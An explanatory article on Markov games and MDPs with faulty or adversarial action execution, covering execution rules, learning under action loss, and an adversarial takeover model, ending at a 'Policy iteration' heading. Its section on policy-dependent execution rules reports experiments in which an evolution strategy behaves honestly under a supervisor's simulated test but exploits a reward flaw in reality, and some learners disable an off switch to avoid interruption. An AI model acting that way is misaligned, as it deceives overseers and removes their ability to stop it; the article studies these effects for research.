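# Markov games with faulty or adversarial action execution, and their relation to robust MDPs and to learning under action noise

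## Intended and executed actions, in decision processes and in games

Theories of sequential decision-making usually assume that the action an agent chooses is the action that takes place. In real systems this is often false. A motor may wear out, a network may drop a command, a human supervisor may override a robot, or an intruder may take over one controller in a power grid. Models of faulty or adversarial action execution describe how an agent should act when it knows that its chosen action may not be the one executed. Some of these models contain a single decision-maker and treat the fault as part of its environment. Others are games in which the players include the source of the fault, or the people and machines that respond to it. Such a game sometimes reduces to a single-agent problem, but in other cases the single-agent version leads to poor decisions. Distinguishing these cases requires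 terms from both decision processes and games.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

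Two functions do most of the work. The state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. The best achievable values, written V and Q without the superscript, satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

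An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and a state is worth as much as the best action in it. V appears on both sides of the equation, but for γ below 1 there is exactly one solution. Value iteration converges to it from any initial guess by repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In each state at least one action reaches the maximum, so an agent in an MDP never needs to randomise.

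*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example with an agent in a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right cell earns 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation for the left cell gives 0.857.

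This corridor already contains an execution fault, since one command in five does nothing. The MDP includes the fault in its transition probabilities, so there is no need to model its cause. Much of the subject concerns when this approach still works.

### Several agents: the Markov game

A Markov game, or stochastic game, has states, transition probabilities and a discount factor like an MDP, but it has several players. In each state, all players choose actions simultaneously, and the joint action (the list of their choices) determines the transition probabilities and a separate reward for each player. With one player, it reduces to an MDP. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*,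 proposed it as a replacement for the MDP when an agent shares its environment with others that adapt. An MDP can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

In a game with several players, the value of a policy depends on what the other players do. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two opponents alternate between two states, and a particular pair of policies earns the first player 6.71, but the second player in that pair plays badly. Against an opponent who always makes the best reply, the first player can guarantee at most 4.74. We can therefore learn little about either policy alone from how the two fared against each other.

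How the players' rewards relate to each other decides what a solution looks like. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Littman writes the value of a state as

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where o is the opponent's action and π(a) is the probability that the agent gives to action a in that state. The maximum of the Bellman equation has become a maximum over a minimum: the agent picks the mixture of actions that does best against the opponent's most damaging reply. Value iteration still converges. What changes is that the best policy may have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors an opponent can beat any fixed choice every time, while playing each option a third of the time guarantees an average of zero.

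In a team game all players receive the same reward. A central planner who controls every player can treat the joint action as one large action and solve an ordinary MDP, but players who choose separately may do much worse. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two players and three actions each. The reward is 10 if both pick the first action, 6 if both pick the second and 4 if both pick the third. It is −20 if one picks the first and the other picks the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. The planner chooses the first action for both players and gets 10. A player whose partner is still choosing at random expects −3.3 from the first action, −4.7 from the second and 1.3 from the third, so it picks the third, and two learners who reason this way end up with 4.

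All remaining cases are general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. The usual solution is an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own policy. In an MDP, an equilibrium is just an optimal policy. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same values, but in a general-sum game they may not. For example, suppose a couple want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. One equilibrium is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and a third, in which both randomise, is worth only 2/3 to each. Every general-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, but because different equilibria may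 have different values, "the value of the game" is not in general a single number.

A Markov game reduces to an MDP for one player when all the others follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state, and this reduction is important for analyzing faults. Averaging the transition probabilities and rewards over the other players' choices gives the MDP, and the best policy in it is the best reply to those players. If their policies also use memory, the reduction still works once the contents of that memory are added to the state. It no longer holds when the other players learn or respond, because the averages then change.

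### The execution rule

So far, the equations have used only the action the agent chose. When faults are possible, the intended action, which the agent's policy selects, can differ from the executed action, which takes effect in the environment and governs the transitions and rewards. The execution rule is the law or player that turns the intended action into the executed one. In an ordinary MDP, the two are always the same. In the simplest faulty case, the rule is a table of probabilities E(ã | s, a), the chance that ã takes effect when the agent intended a in state s. The fault probability κ is the chance per step that the agent's command fails and something other than its policy determines the executed action. The replacement may match the intended action, so κ can be larger than the chance that the two actions differ.

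Some execution rules do not fit in such a table. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, use a more general form, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that action a takes effect in state s given the agent's entire policy π. Their examples are defects in a robot's actuators, damage the agent does to itself, safety constraints and human intervention. A constraint might forbid the third of three actions and rescale the probabilities of the other two, so that a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

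Their supervisor example shows why the model has to include the whole policy. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in a simulation and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. The action executed in one state therefore depends on what the agent would have done in a different state.

This also determines when a fault can be included in the transition probabilities, as the slip in the corridor was. Langlois and Everitt point out that this requires the rule to depend only on what the policy selects in the current state. A slipping wheel meets this condition, but a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy does not.

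False observations and corrupted rewards are easy to confuse with faulty execution. When an observation is false, the agent chooses an action using wrong information about the state, but the environment executes the action it chose. When a reward is corrupted, the agent observes the state correctly and its intended action is executed, but it learns from the wrong reward.

### The ledge

A small example distinguishes most of the models. An agent must reach a goal by one of two routes. The short route has two moves, one onto a ledge and one from the ledge to the goal. The long route has six moves and is safe. Each move costs 1. On the ledge the agent has two actions, step forward and step off. Stepping off causes a fall, which costs a further 100 and ends the episode. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Commands can fail only on the ledge.

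If commands always work, the Bellman equation gives stepping forward from the ledge a value of −1 and stepping off a value of −101, so the ledge has value −1. At the start, the short route is worth −1 − 1 = −2 and the long route −6, so the agent takes the short route and is better off by 4. No sensible agent intends to step off, but the action is included because the execution rule might select it.

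Littman warns that dropping the discount factor leaves some Markov games with no optimal strategy, because postponing a risky action forever can be advantageous. Shapley's games avoid this problem because every step has some chance of ending play, which keeps the expected payoffs finite (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). The ledge does not meet that condition on every move, but it does not need to, since both routes are short, both actions on the ledge end the episode, and every extra move reduces the total reward.

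*Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) gives a larger example of the same kind. It adapts the textbook Cliff Walking exercise into a grid with puddles, where each move has a reward of −1 and entering a puddle has a reward of −1,000. A standard learning algorithm that does not account for faults finds the shortest path, which takes ten moves and runs right beside the puddles.

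### Three questions that sort the models

A model of commands failing on the ledge must specify, among other things, who or what picks the replacement action. If a coin toss picks between "forward" and "off", half of all replacements are "forward" and do no harm. An adversary who wants the agent to fall always picks "off", which makes a fall more likely for the same κ. In the model of Klima and colleagues, control passes between the agent and an outside policy with known probabilities, and the outside policy may act at random, try to minimise the agent's return or pursue some other goal. In the takeover model from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), an adversary picks the executed action with probability κ (written α in the paper).

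The models also differ in what the replacement can depend on. A random fault may depend only on the state. An adversary may know the agent's policy from watching it, or may even see the intended action before choosing, and this order of moves can change the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose opponent sees its throw first loses every round, even if it randomises. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about robust MDPs, in which the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. A deterministic policy is good enough if those probabilities can be chosen after the action, but the agent may gain by randomising if they must be fixed beforehand. When engineers train an agent against a learned adversary, the order of moves depends on whether the adversary's network receives the agent's action as an input. The order doesn't matter on the ledge, because the agent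 always intends to step forward and the adversary learns nothing by seeing the action.

By the averaging argument above, the transition probabilities can include other players with fixed strategies, and often the execution fault as well. They cannot include players who adapt, and Littman's experiments indicate how badly a policy can do against such players. He trained policies for a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid, one of them using ordinary Q-learning, a method built for MDPs, against a second Q-learner. This policy won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written strategy. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won no games against that challenger. Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. A policy trained with Littman's minimax version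 of the algorithm still won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger. In theory it should have broken even, and the shortfall suggests that training had stopped too early.

No commands failed in that soccer game. When commands can fail, the other players can respond to the faults as well. If they discover that an agent's commands tend to fail in one place, a rival can steer play towards it and a teammate can steer play away. A model that averages the other players' past behaviour into its transition probabilities will not capture either response.

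## Random faults and what a learner makes of them

A single-agent model is usually enough if chance alone decides which commands fail and nobody reacts to the failures. The model must still include everything the fault depends on. A learning agent can also go wrong by crediting a result to the wrong action.

### Folding a known fault into the transitions

The slip in the three-cell corridor was part of the transition probabilities from the start. We can do the same with any fault whose execution rule is a fixed table E(ã | s, a). The environment responds to the executed action ã, so averaging over the possible executed actions gives the transition probabilities and rewards that belong to the intended action a:

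P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã E(ã | s, a) P(s′ | s, ã)

R′(s, a) = Σ_ã E(ã | s, a) R(s, ã)

P′ and R′ depend only on the current state and the intended action. Together with the original states and discount factor, they form an ordinary MDP, so everything that holds for MDPs holds for this agent. If sending a command carries a penalty, such as for the energy used by a radio transmission, R′ includes the full penalty because the agent incurs it whether or not the command gets through.

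Whether a given fault probability changes the best route depends on what replaces the failed command. In the ledge example with κ = 0.05, if the agent stands still after a fault and loses one move, the value of the ledge satisfies V = −1 + κV. This gives V = −1/(1 − κ) ≈ −1.05, so the short route is worth −2.05. The long route, at −6, would be better only if κ were above 0.8. If the agent instead executes "forward" or "off" with equal probability after a fault, it falls with probability κ/2. The ledge is then worth −1 − 100 × κ/2 = −3.5, and the short route is worth −4.5. The short route is still better at κ = 0.05, but the long route is better once κ exceeds 0.08.

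In the coin-toss case, the fault changes whether the agent should go onto the ledge, but not what it should do there. This is true whenever the replacement does not depend on the command. Let Q(s, a) be the value of actually executing a in state s, with faults still possible later. Commanding a is then worth (1 − κ) Q(s, a) plus κ times the average of Q over the replacements, which is the same for every a. So the best command is still the action with the highest Q(s, a).

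A fault that depends on the command can reverse this. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If its choices took effect only a quarter of the time, these probabilities would swap, and the mouse should choose left because it would then usually slip right.

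The averaging assumes that the table E depends only on the current state and the command, and does not change between steps. To compute the best policy, the agent must also see the state and know the table. Each of these assumptions can fail in real equipment.

### Commands that stay in force

When a command is lost, many actuators repeat the last one that arrived, so the executed action depends on an earlier action that the state does not include. Adding that action to the state solves this. In the enlarged state (s, ã₋), ã₋ is the last executed action. The actuator executes ã₋ again if the new command is lost, and otherwise executes the new command, which then replaces ã₋. The enlarged state is Markov, so the averaging works as before, but this multiplies the number of states by the number of actions.

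On the ledge, repeating the previous action when a command is lost can be better or worse than taking a random one. If repeating the move that brought the agent onto the ledge would carry it to the goal, a lost command does no harm and the short route has a value of −2. If repeating that move would carry the agent over the edge, every lost command causes a fall and the route's value is −2 − 100κ, or −7 at κ = 0.05. A model that omits the previous action cannot distinguish these cases.

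Control engineers have compared holding the last executed input with switching the input off. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, considers a linear system whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the executed input, and A and B are matrices. The cost is quadratic in the deviations of the state and in the inputs that reach the system. He analyses holding by stacking the state and the last executed input into one vector and applying dynamic programming to it.

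Neither strategy is always better, even when x is a single number. Holding the previous input seems natural while the system is far from rest, because the right input is then probably close to it. Near rest, the right input is close to zero, which favours switching off. Which strategy is better depends on κ and on how the cost weighs states against inputs. Schenato suspects that other researchers chose the zero input mainly because it simplifies the equations.

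His analysis also shows that there may be no good solution even when the model is correct. Suppose the next state is 2x + u and a lost command sets u to zero. A delivered command can bring x back to zero, but a lost one doubles x and so quadruples its square. The expected square shrinks only if 4κ is below 1. If the link loses a quarter of the commands or more, no linear controller can keep the expected total cost finite. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, by contrast, values stay finite for every κ.

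### Outages that last

Losses often come in bursts, because a radio link that has just failed will probably fail again. Suppose lost commands leave the agent standing on the ledge, a working link goes down with probability 0.05 per step, and a failed link stays down with probability 0.9 per step. In the long run, the link is down a third of the time. The short route is worth −2.5 if the link is working when the agent sets out, but −11 if it is down, because the agent can then expect to spend ten moves on the ledge.

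An agent that can see whether the link works takes the short route when it does and the long route when it does not, and averages −3.67. An agent that assumes losses are independent and occur at the long-run rate of one in three values the short route at −2.5 in both conditions, so it always takes that route and averages −5.33.

The better agent's state includes a fault mode m, which describes the condition of the equipment and has its own transition probabilities. The execution rule becomes E(ã | s, m, a). *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) uses this approach for wireless control, with a finite Markov chain governing the losses. The controller learns from an acknowledgement whether its message arrived and what condition the channel was in. When a message fails, the actuator applies a scaled copy of the last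 input. This rule includes zero input and held input as special cases and suits actuators that cannot drop to zero at once.

If the agent cannot see the mode, it has to infer it. Its belief is the probability of each mode given everything it has observed so far, and it updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every step. The belief contains all the information about the mode in past observations, so the state and the belief together are Markov. The problem is again an MDP, but a harder one because the belief can take a continuum of values. In the example, let b be the probability that the link is down at the start. The short route is worth −2.5(1 − b) − 11b, which is better than −6 as long as b is below about 0.41.

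### When nobody reports the loss

In an ordinary MDP, the agent does not need to know whether its last command was executed, because it sees the new state and needs nothing else to act optimally. Knowing becomes valuable when its observations of the state are noisy, when a lost command leaves an earlier one running, or when the agent is still learning what its actions do.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2005), in *LQG Control with Missing Observation and Control Packets*, analyse the control of a linear system with a noisy state. The controller estimates the state from noisy measurements, and both the measurements and the controller's commands can be lost in transmission. They compare two kinds of link, named after internet protocols. The receiver acknowledges each command in a TCP-like link but not in a UDP-like one.

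With acknowledgements, the accuracy of the state estimate does not depend on the commands, so engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately, and the best command is a linear function of the estimated state. Without acknowledgements, it is uncertain whether a command of size u moved the system. If a delivered command shifts the state by exactly u, this uncertainty adds κ(1 − κ)u² to the variance of the next prediction. At κ = 0.05, a command of size 10 adds 4.75. A large command may correct a large error, but it also makes the next state harder to predict, and the best command has to balance these effects. Sinopoli and colleagues prove with a one-dimensional example that the best command without acknowledgements is generally not a linear function of the estimate, and they find no closed formula for it. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (2019) proves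 that, for linear optimal controllers, the expected quadratic cost is higher without acknowledgements than with them.

Learning is easiest to study in a bandit problem, which has no changing state, only K actions (arms) with unknown average rewards. The learner's regret over T rounds is the reward it misses by not executing the best arm every time. In *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2024), the learner sends its choices to a distant device, such as a drone or a medical micro-robot, over a link that loses each choice with probability κ. The learner observes the reward but not whether the choice arrived.

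If the device replaces a lost choice with a random arm, the learner still faces an ordinary bandit. Choosing arm a earns (1 − κ)μ_a + κμ̄ on average, where μ_a is the arm's own mean and μ̄ is the mean over all arms. The best arm remains the best, but by this formula the gap between any two arms is multiplied by 1 − κ, so telling them apart takes more rounds. Hanna and colleagues write that the gaps do not change, which contradicts their own formula. Regret grows in proportion to κT because the device keeps playing random arms even after the learner has found the best one. No learner could prevent this, since regret is measured against an agent whose choices are never lost.

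If the device instead repeats the last arm it received, losses do harm while the learner is still switching arms, but not once it has settled on the best one. Suppose three arms pay 0, 1 and 0.9 on average, the learner cycles through them in that order, and κ is 0.5. Many of the rewards it credits to the best arm come from the arm that pays 0, and many it credits to the 0.9 arm come from the best one. The best arm therefore appears to average 0.70 and the 0.9 arm 0.80, so the learner prefers the wrong arm, and more data from the same cycle will not correct the mistake.

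Hanna and colleagues solve this by having the learner send each choice 2 log T / log(1/κ) times, rounded up, and count only the last reward. For T = 10,000 rounds and κ = 0.5, that means 27 times. This works on top of any bandit algorithm and raises its worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/√(1 − κ). A second method stays with each arm for a long stretch and discards the first half of the rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret is √(KT) + K/(1 − κ). The first term is the regret of learning over a perfect link, and the second is roughly the time needed to get one message through for each arm. Hanna and colleagues also consider treating the wrongly credited rewards as corrupted data, but around κT rewards could be wrong, and the best known algorithms for corrupted rewards would then have regret linear in T.

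*Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that the worst-case regret has the same order even if the device reports every lost message. The proof uses K problems, each with a different arm that gives a reward of 1 while all the others give 0. In the first K/(4(1 − κ)) rounds, only about K/4 messages arrive, so most arms remain untested, and knowing which messages failed does not change that. Reports do make the algorithm simpler, because the learner can resend a choice until it arrives and does not need to know κ in advance.

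Ignoring losses is much worse than handling them without reports. *Multi-Agent Bandit Learning through Heterogeneous Action Erasure Channels* (2023) considers a learner that directs several devices, whose loss rates may be as different as 0.1 and 0.9. According to Karakas and colleagues, this work showed that algorithms that ignore the losses can have regret linear in T.

Acknowledgements matter more for control than for these bandits because a physical system keeps moving while the learner resends a message, whereas a bandit's arms do not change.

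### Which action the learner records

An agent that starts without knowing P or E can learn action values from experience. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. When commands can fail, the designer must decide whether a in this update is the intended or the executed action.

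If the learner records the intended action, its data follow P′ and R′, so it learns the MDP that includes the fault without needing the value of κ. If it records the executed action, its data follow the original P and R. The target also assumes that the agent can execute the best action in the next state. The learner therefore finds the best policy for acting without faults, however many faults it experiences.

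On the ledge, with κ = 0.1 and coin-toss replacement, a learner that records its intended actions values the short route at −7 and takes the long one. A learner that records executed actions attributes every fall to "step off", which it never intends to choose. It therefore values the short route at −2, keeps taking it and earns −7 on average.

Recording executed actions is sometimes the right choice. If a safety driver corrects a car during training but will not be there later, the car should not learn to rely on the corrections. Data on executed actions also remain valid when the fault changes. An agent that records both intended and executed actions can estimate P from the executed actions and E by comparing the two, then recompute its policy if κ rises.

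A third approach builds an assumed fault into the target. In Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, the learner averages the next state's value over the policies that may be in control there. If the only alternative to its own is a uniformly random policy, the target becomes

r + γ [(1 − κ) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + κ × the average of Q(s′, a′) over all actions]

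The state could include a marker for who is in control, but this would double the number of states. The paper changes the target instead because the agent can then prepare for faults that never occur in training, although someone has to supply a value for κ.

### Exploration as an execution fault

Learners usually explore by taking some actions at random. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action it currently values most with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random one with probability ε. If we treat the most valued action as the intended one, this exploration is a uniformly random execution fault with κ = ε, caused by the agent itself.

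Q-learning does not account for this fault, because its target uses the maximum over next actions, as if the agent would stop exploring from the next step on. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, exploratory or not. Expected SARSA replaces this sample with the average over the agent's policy. With ε-greedy exploration, that average gives exactly the random-fault target above, with ε in place of κ. Klima and colleagues also note this connection, and interpret an earlier convergence proof, for learners that never stop exploring, as a result about random failures.

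If the agent explores on the ledge with ε = 0.1 and there are no other faults, SARSA values the short route at −7 and learns to take the long one. Q-learning values the short route at −2 and learns to take it, but averages −7 while exploration continues. If exploration then stops and both policies stay fixed, the Q-learning policy earns −2 and the SARSA policy earns −6. Learning the long route is therefore useful if real faults will occur at a similar rate after training, and wasteful otherwise. If ε falls to zero while learning continues, SARSA's values approach those of Q-learning.

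Exploration can also add to a real fault. With κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a random action replaces the agent's preferred action with probability 0.0975, above the threshold of 0.08. A SARSA learner that records its intended actions therefore chooses the long route, even though the short route is better at κ = 0.05 once exploration ends.

The textbook Cliff Walking task is a larger example of the same effect. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the chance of an exploratory fall is 2.5% for each step along the edge, or about 22% over ten steps. A path farther from the edge takes a few more moves, so it has a higher expected return while the agent is exploring but a lower one afterwards.

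Klima and colleagues ran Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA on this task with the exploration rate ε fixed at 0.1. In one version commands always worked, in another a random action replaced 10% of them, and in a third an attacker chose the most damaging action 10% of the time. Average returns were highest in the first version and lowest in the third. SARSA learned different paths at different learning rates, while the other methods converged to the same result at every rate. Klima and colleagues attribute this partly to the higher variance of SARSA's updates, which depend on a single sampled action. Expected SARSA responds to the same exploration noise without this instability.

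### Rules that depend on the whole policy

Choosing between intended and executed actions is more complicated when the execution rule depends on more than the current command. Langlois and Everitt define a modified-action MDP as an ordinary MDP combined with a policy-dependent execution rule, P_A(a | π, s). They ask which policies standard algorithms learn in this setting when they record the executed action.

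Evolution strategies test complete policies and favour those with the highest total reward. They make no assumptions about how a policy leads to actions, so they search for the policy that is best under the modification. Q-learning's target, however, does not include P_A, so its solution is the optimal policy for the same MDP without any modification. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already proved this for interruptions, and Langlois and Everitt extend it to arbitrary rules. Their convergence proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary exploration cannot guarantee this, because a supervisor may block a particular action every time.

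Two variants of SARSA differ in the next action they use in the target. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes effect, so it accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. On very slippery ice, for example, the mouse using Empirical Sarsa would learn that arriving on the right is good and would choose right, even though choosing right usually takes it left.

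Jan Leike and colleagues had observed earlier that Q-learning ignores such modifications and SARSA does not. They suggested that this was because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it evaluates a policy other than the one it follows, while SARSA is on-policy and evaluates the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the modification, so this explanation fails.

The equations behind Empirical Sarsa may have no solution. In one example, the first action is worth 2 and the second −2, while the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9. The rule replaces the third action with the second only if the policy always chooses the third. Under any other policy the third action looks best, which pushes the policy towards always choosing it. Once the policy always chooses it, the third action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the first looks better.

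The main experiment assigns rewards to the example of the supervisor who tests a policy in simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated and a real task and gets the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and all runs of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The values in the last column of the table follow from these rewards when the agent does not explore.

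| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose the real task would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with this behaviour because of how the program broke ties, but then learned something worse. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, although it needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor can see that the reward is wrong.

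Two further tasks, based on designs by Leike and colleagues, show that ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward, but drinking it brings on a fault in which random actions, mostly away from the goal, replace 90% of the agent's commands. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa behaved inconsistently with the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

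Q-learning can produce the desired behaviour in both tasks if the designer changes which actions it records. In the first task, a learner that records executed actions ignores the supervisor. In the second, recording intended actions makes the effects of the whisky part of the transitions, so the learner learns to avoid them.

Langlois and Everitt also describe their results in terms of incentives, derived from diagrams of how the variables influence each other. An algorithm may have an incentive to steer towards states with less interference, as in disabling the switch, or to shape its policy so that the supervisor does not intervene. Kenton and colleagues question this kind of analysis and name Langlois and Everitt's paper among its applications. In their example of a recommender system, the same diagram is compatible with opposite conclusions, depending on how the designers built the system's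 model of the user. This objection does not affect the results above, which follow from the update equations and the experiments. Kenton and colleagues would instead change how actions affect the world, let the system adapt, and observe whether its policy changes. If we change only P_A, Q-learning with executed actions will end up with the same policy, but the evolution strategy may end up with a different one.

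A final experiment uses a rule that depends only on the policy in the current state but still does not fit into a table E(ã | s, a). Three arms pay 1, 0 and −1, and the rule executes each arm with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so the arms the policy is least likely to choose are the most likely to be executed. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first arm and earned −0.46. Always choosing the third would earn 0.46, but the evolution strategy found a mixture of all three that earned 0.55. In an ordinary MDP with three actions, randomising could never beat the best single action. To represent this rule as an MDP, we would have to treat the whole probability distribution as the agent's action. REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly in response to reward, earned the least, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt show that it behaves differently from the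 other algorithms but leave the explanation to future work.

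## An adversary that sometimes takes over the action

An adversary that takes over some of the agent's actions can plan ahead, not just pick the action that does the most immediate harm. It can use one takeover to move the agent to a state where a later takeover will do more damage. We therefore have to work out the adversary's policy to find the agent's best policy, which makes the problem a game.

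### The takeover model as a zero-sum game

In the takeover model of Tessler and colleagues, the agent's intended action is executed with probability 1 − κ at each step. With probability κ, an adversary takes over and picks an action from the same set. Takeovers occur independently across steps, so the adversary cannot choose when they happen. Tessler and colleagues compare a takeover to someone suddenly pushing a robot.

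The adversary tries to minimize the agent's return. A policy's value is its return against the adversary that is worst for it, and the agent looks for the policy that maximizes this value.

To write this as a Markov game, let both players name an action at every step, a for the agent and b for the adversary, before chance decides which of them takes effect. The rewards and transition probabilities for the pair are then averages of the original ones:

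R_κ(s, a, b) = (1 − κ) R(s, a) + κ R(s, b)

P_κ(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − κ) P(s′ | s, a) + κ P(s′ | s, b)

The states and the discount factor stay the same. The adversary's gain is the agent's loss, so the game is zero-sum and each state has a single value V(s).

### The value equation

Let Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). This is the value of actually executing a in state s, with takeovers possible from the next step on. If the players name a and b, the definitions of R_κ and P_κ give the pair the value

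(1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ Q(s, b)

In a general zero-sum game both players may randomise. Let π(a) and σ(b) be the probabilities with which the agent and the adversary name their actions. The value of the state is then

V(s) = max_π min_σ Σ_a Σ_b π(a) σ(b) [(1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ Q(s, b)]

Each player's probabilities sum to 1, so the double sum splits in two:

V(s) = max_π min_σ [(1 − κ) Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a) + κ Σ_b σ(b) Q(s, b)]

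The agent's probabilities appear only in the first sum and the adversary's only in the second. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the agent does best by putting all its probability on the action with the highest Q. By the same reasoning, the adversary puts all of its probability on the action with the lowest. This leaves

V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a Q(s, a) + κ min_b Q(s, b)

So the agent has a deterministic optimal policy, which is unusual in a zero-sum game. The maximum and minimum can also be taken in either order. The adversary gains nothing by seeing the intended action before choosing its own, because the worst action to execute is the same whatever the agent intended.

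Rock-paper-scissors does not split in this way, because the payoff from playing rock depends on what the opponent plays. The takeover model has no such interaction, because only one of the two chosen actions takes effect. If the environment instead executes a blend of both actions, the two choices do interact, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent may then have to randomise.

The derivation treats each state separately, so κ can differ between states. If κ = 0 in every state, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation, and if κ = 1 in every state, the agent's choices have no effect.

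### Why the agent behaves differently

As with the coin toss, the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q. Its behaviour changes only because Q(s, a) includes the values of the states that follow, and the risk of takeovers lowers some of those values more than others. The agent therefore avoids states where the worst available action is very bad.

On the ledge, stepping forward is worth −1 and stepping off is worth −101. At κ = 0.05, the ledge is worth 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−101) = −6, so the short route is worth −7. The agent should now take the long route, which is worth −6. In general, the short route under takeover is worth −2 − 100κ, which falls below −6 once κ exceeds 0.04, half the threshold for the coin toss.

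In the takeover model, the adversary chooses the worst action for the agent, but the agent's value is an average over whether a takeover happens. At κ = 0.03 the agent takes the short route, whose expected return is −5, despite a 3% chance of ending with −102. An agent that judged each route by its worst possible outcome would avoid the short route at any κ above zero.

Now suppose the adversary can also take over at the start and send the agent along either route. At κ = 0.05 it sends the agent to the ledge. That move carries no greater penalty than any other, but it exposes the agent to a second takeover. At κ = 0.02 the short route is worth −4, and the adversary sends the agent the long way round, because the four extra moves lower the agent's expected return more than the small risk of a second takeover would. So the most damaging action in one state depends on how likely takeovers are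 in later states.

If we knew the adversary's policy, we could include it in the transition probabilities, as we did with random faults. In the ledge example, the table E would assign probability κ to "off" and the remaining probability to the intended action, and the resulting MDP would give the same values. We need the game to work out what the adversary will do.

### Policy iteration

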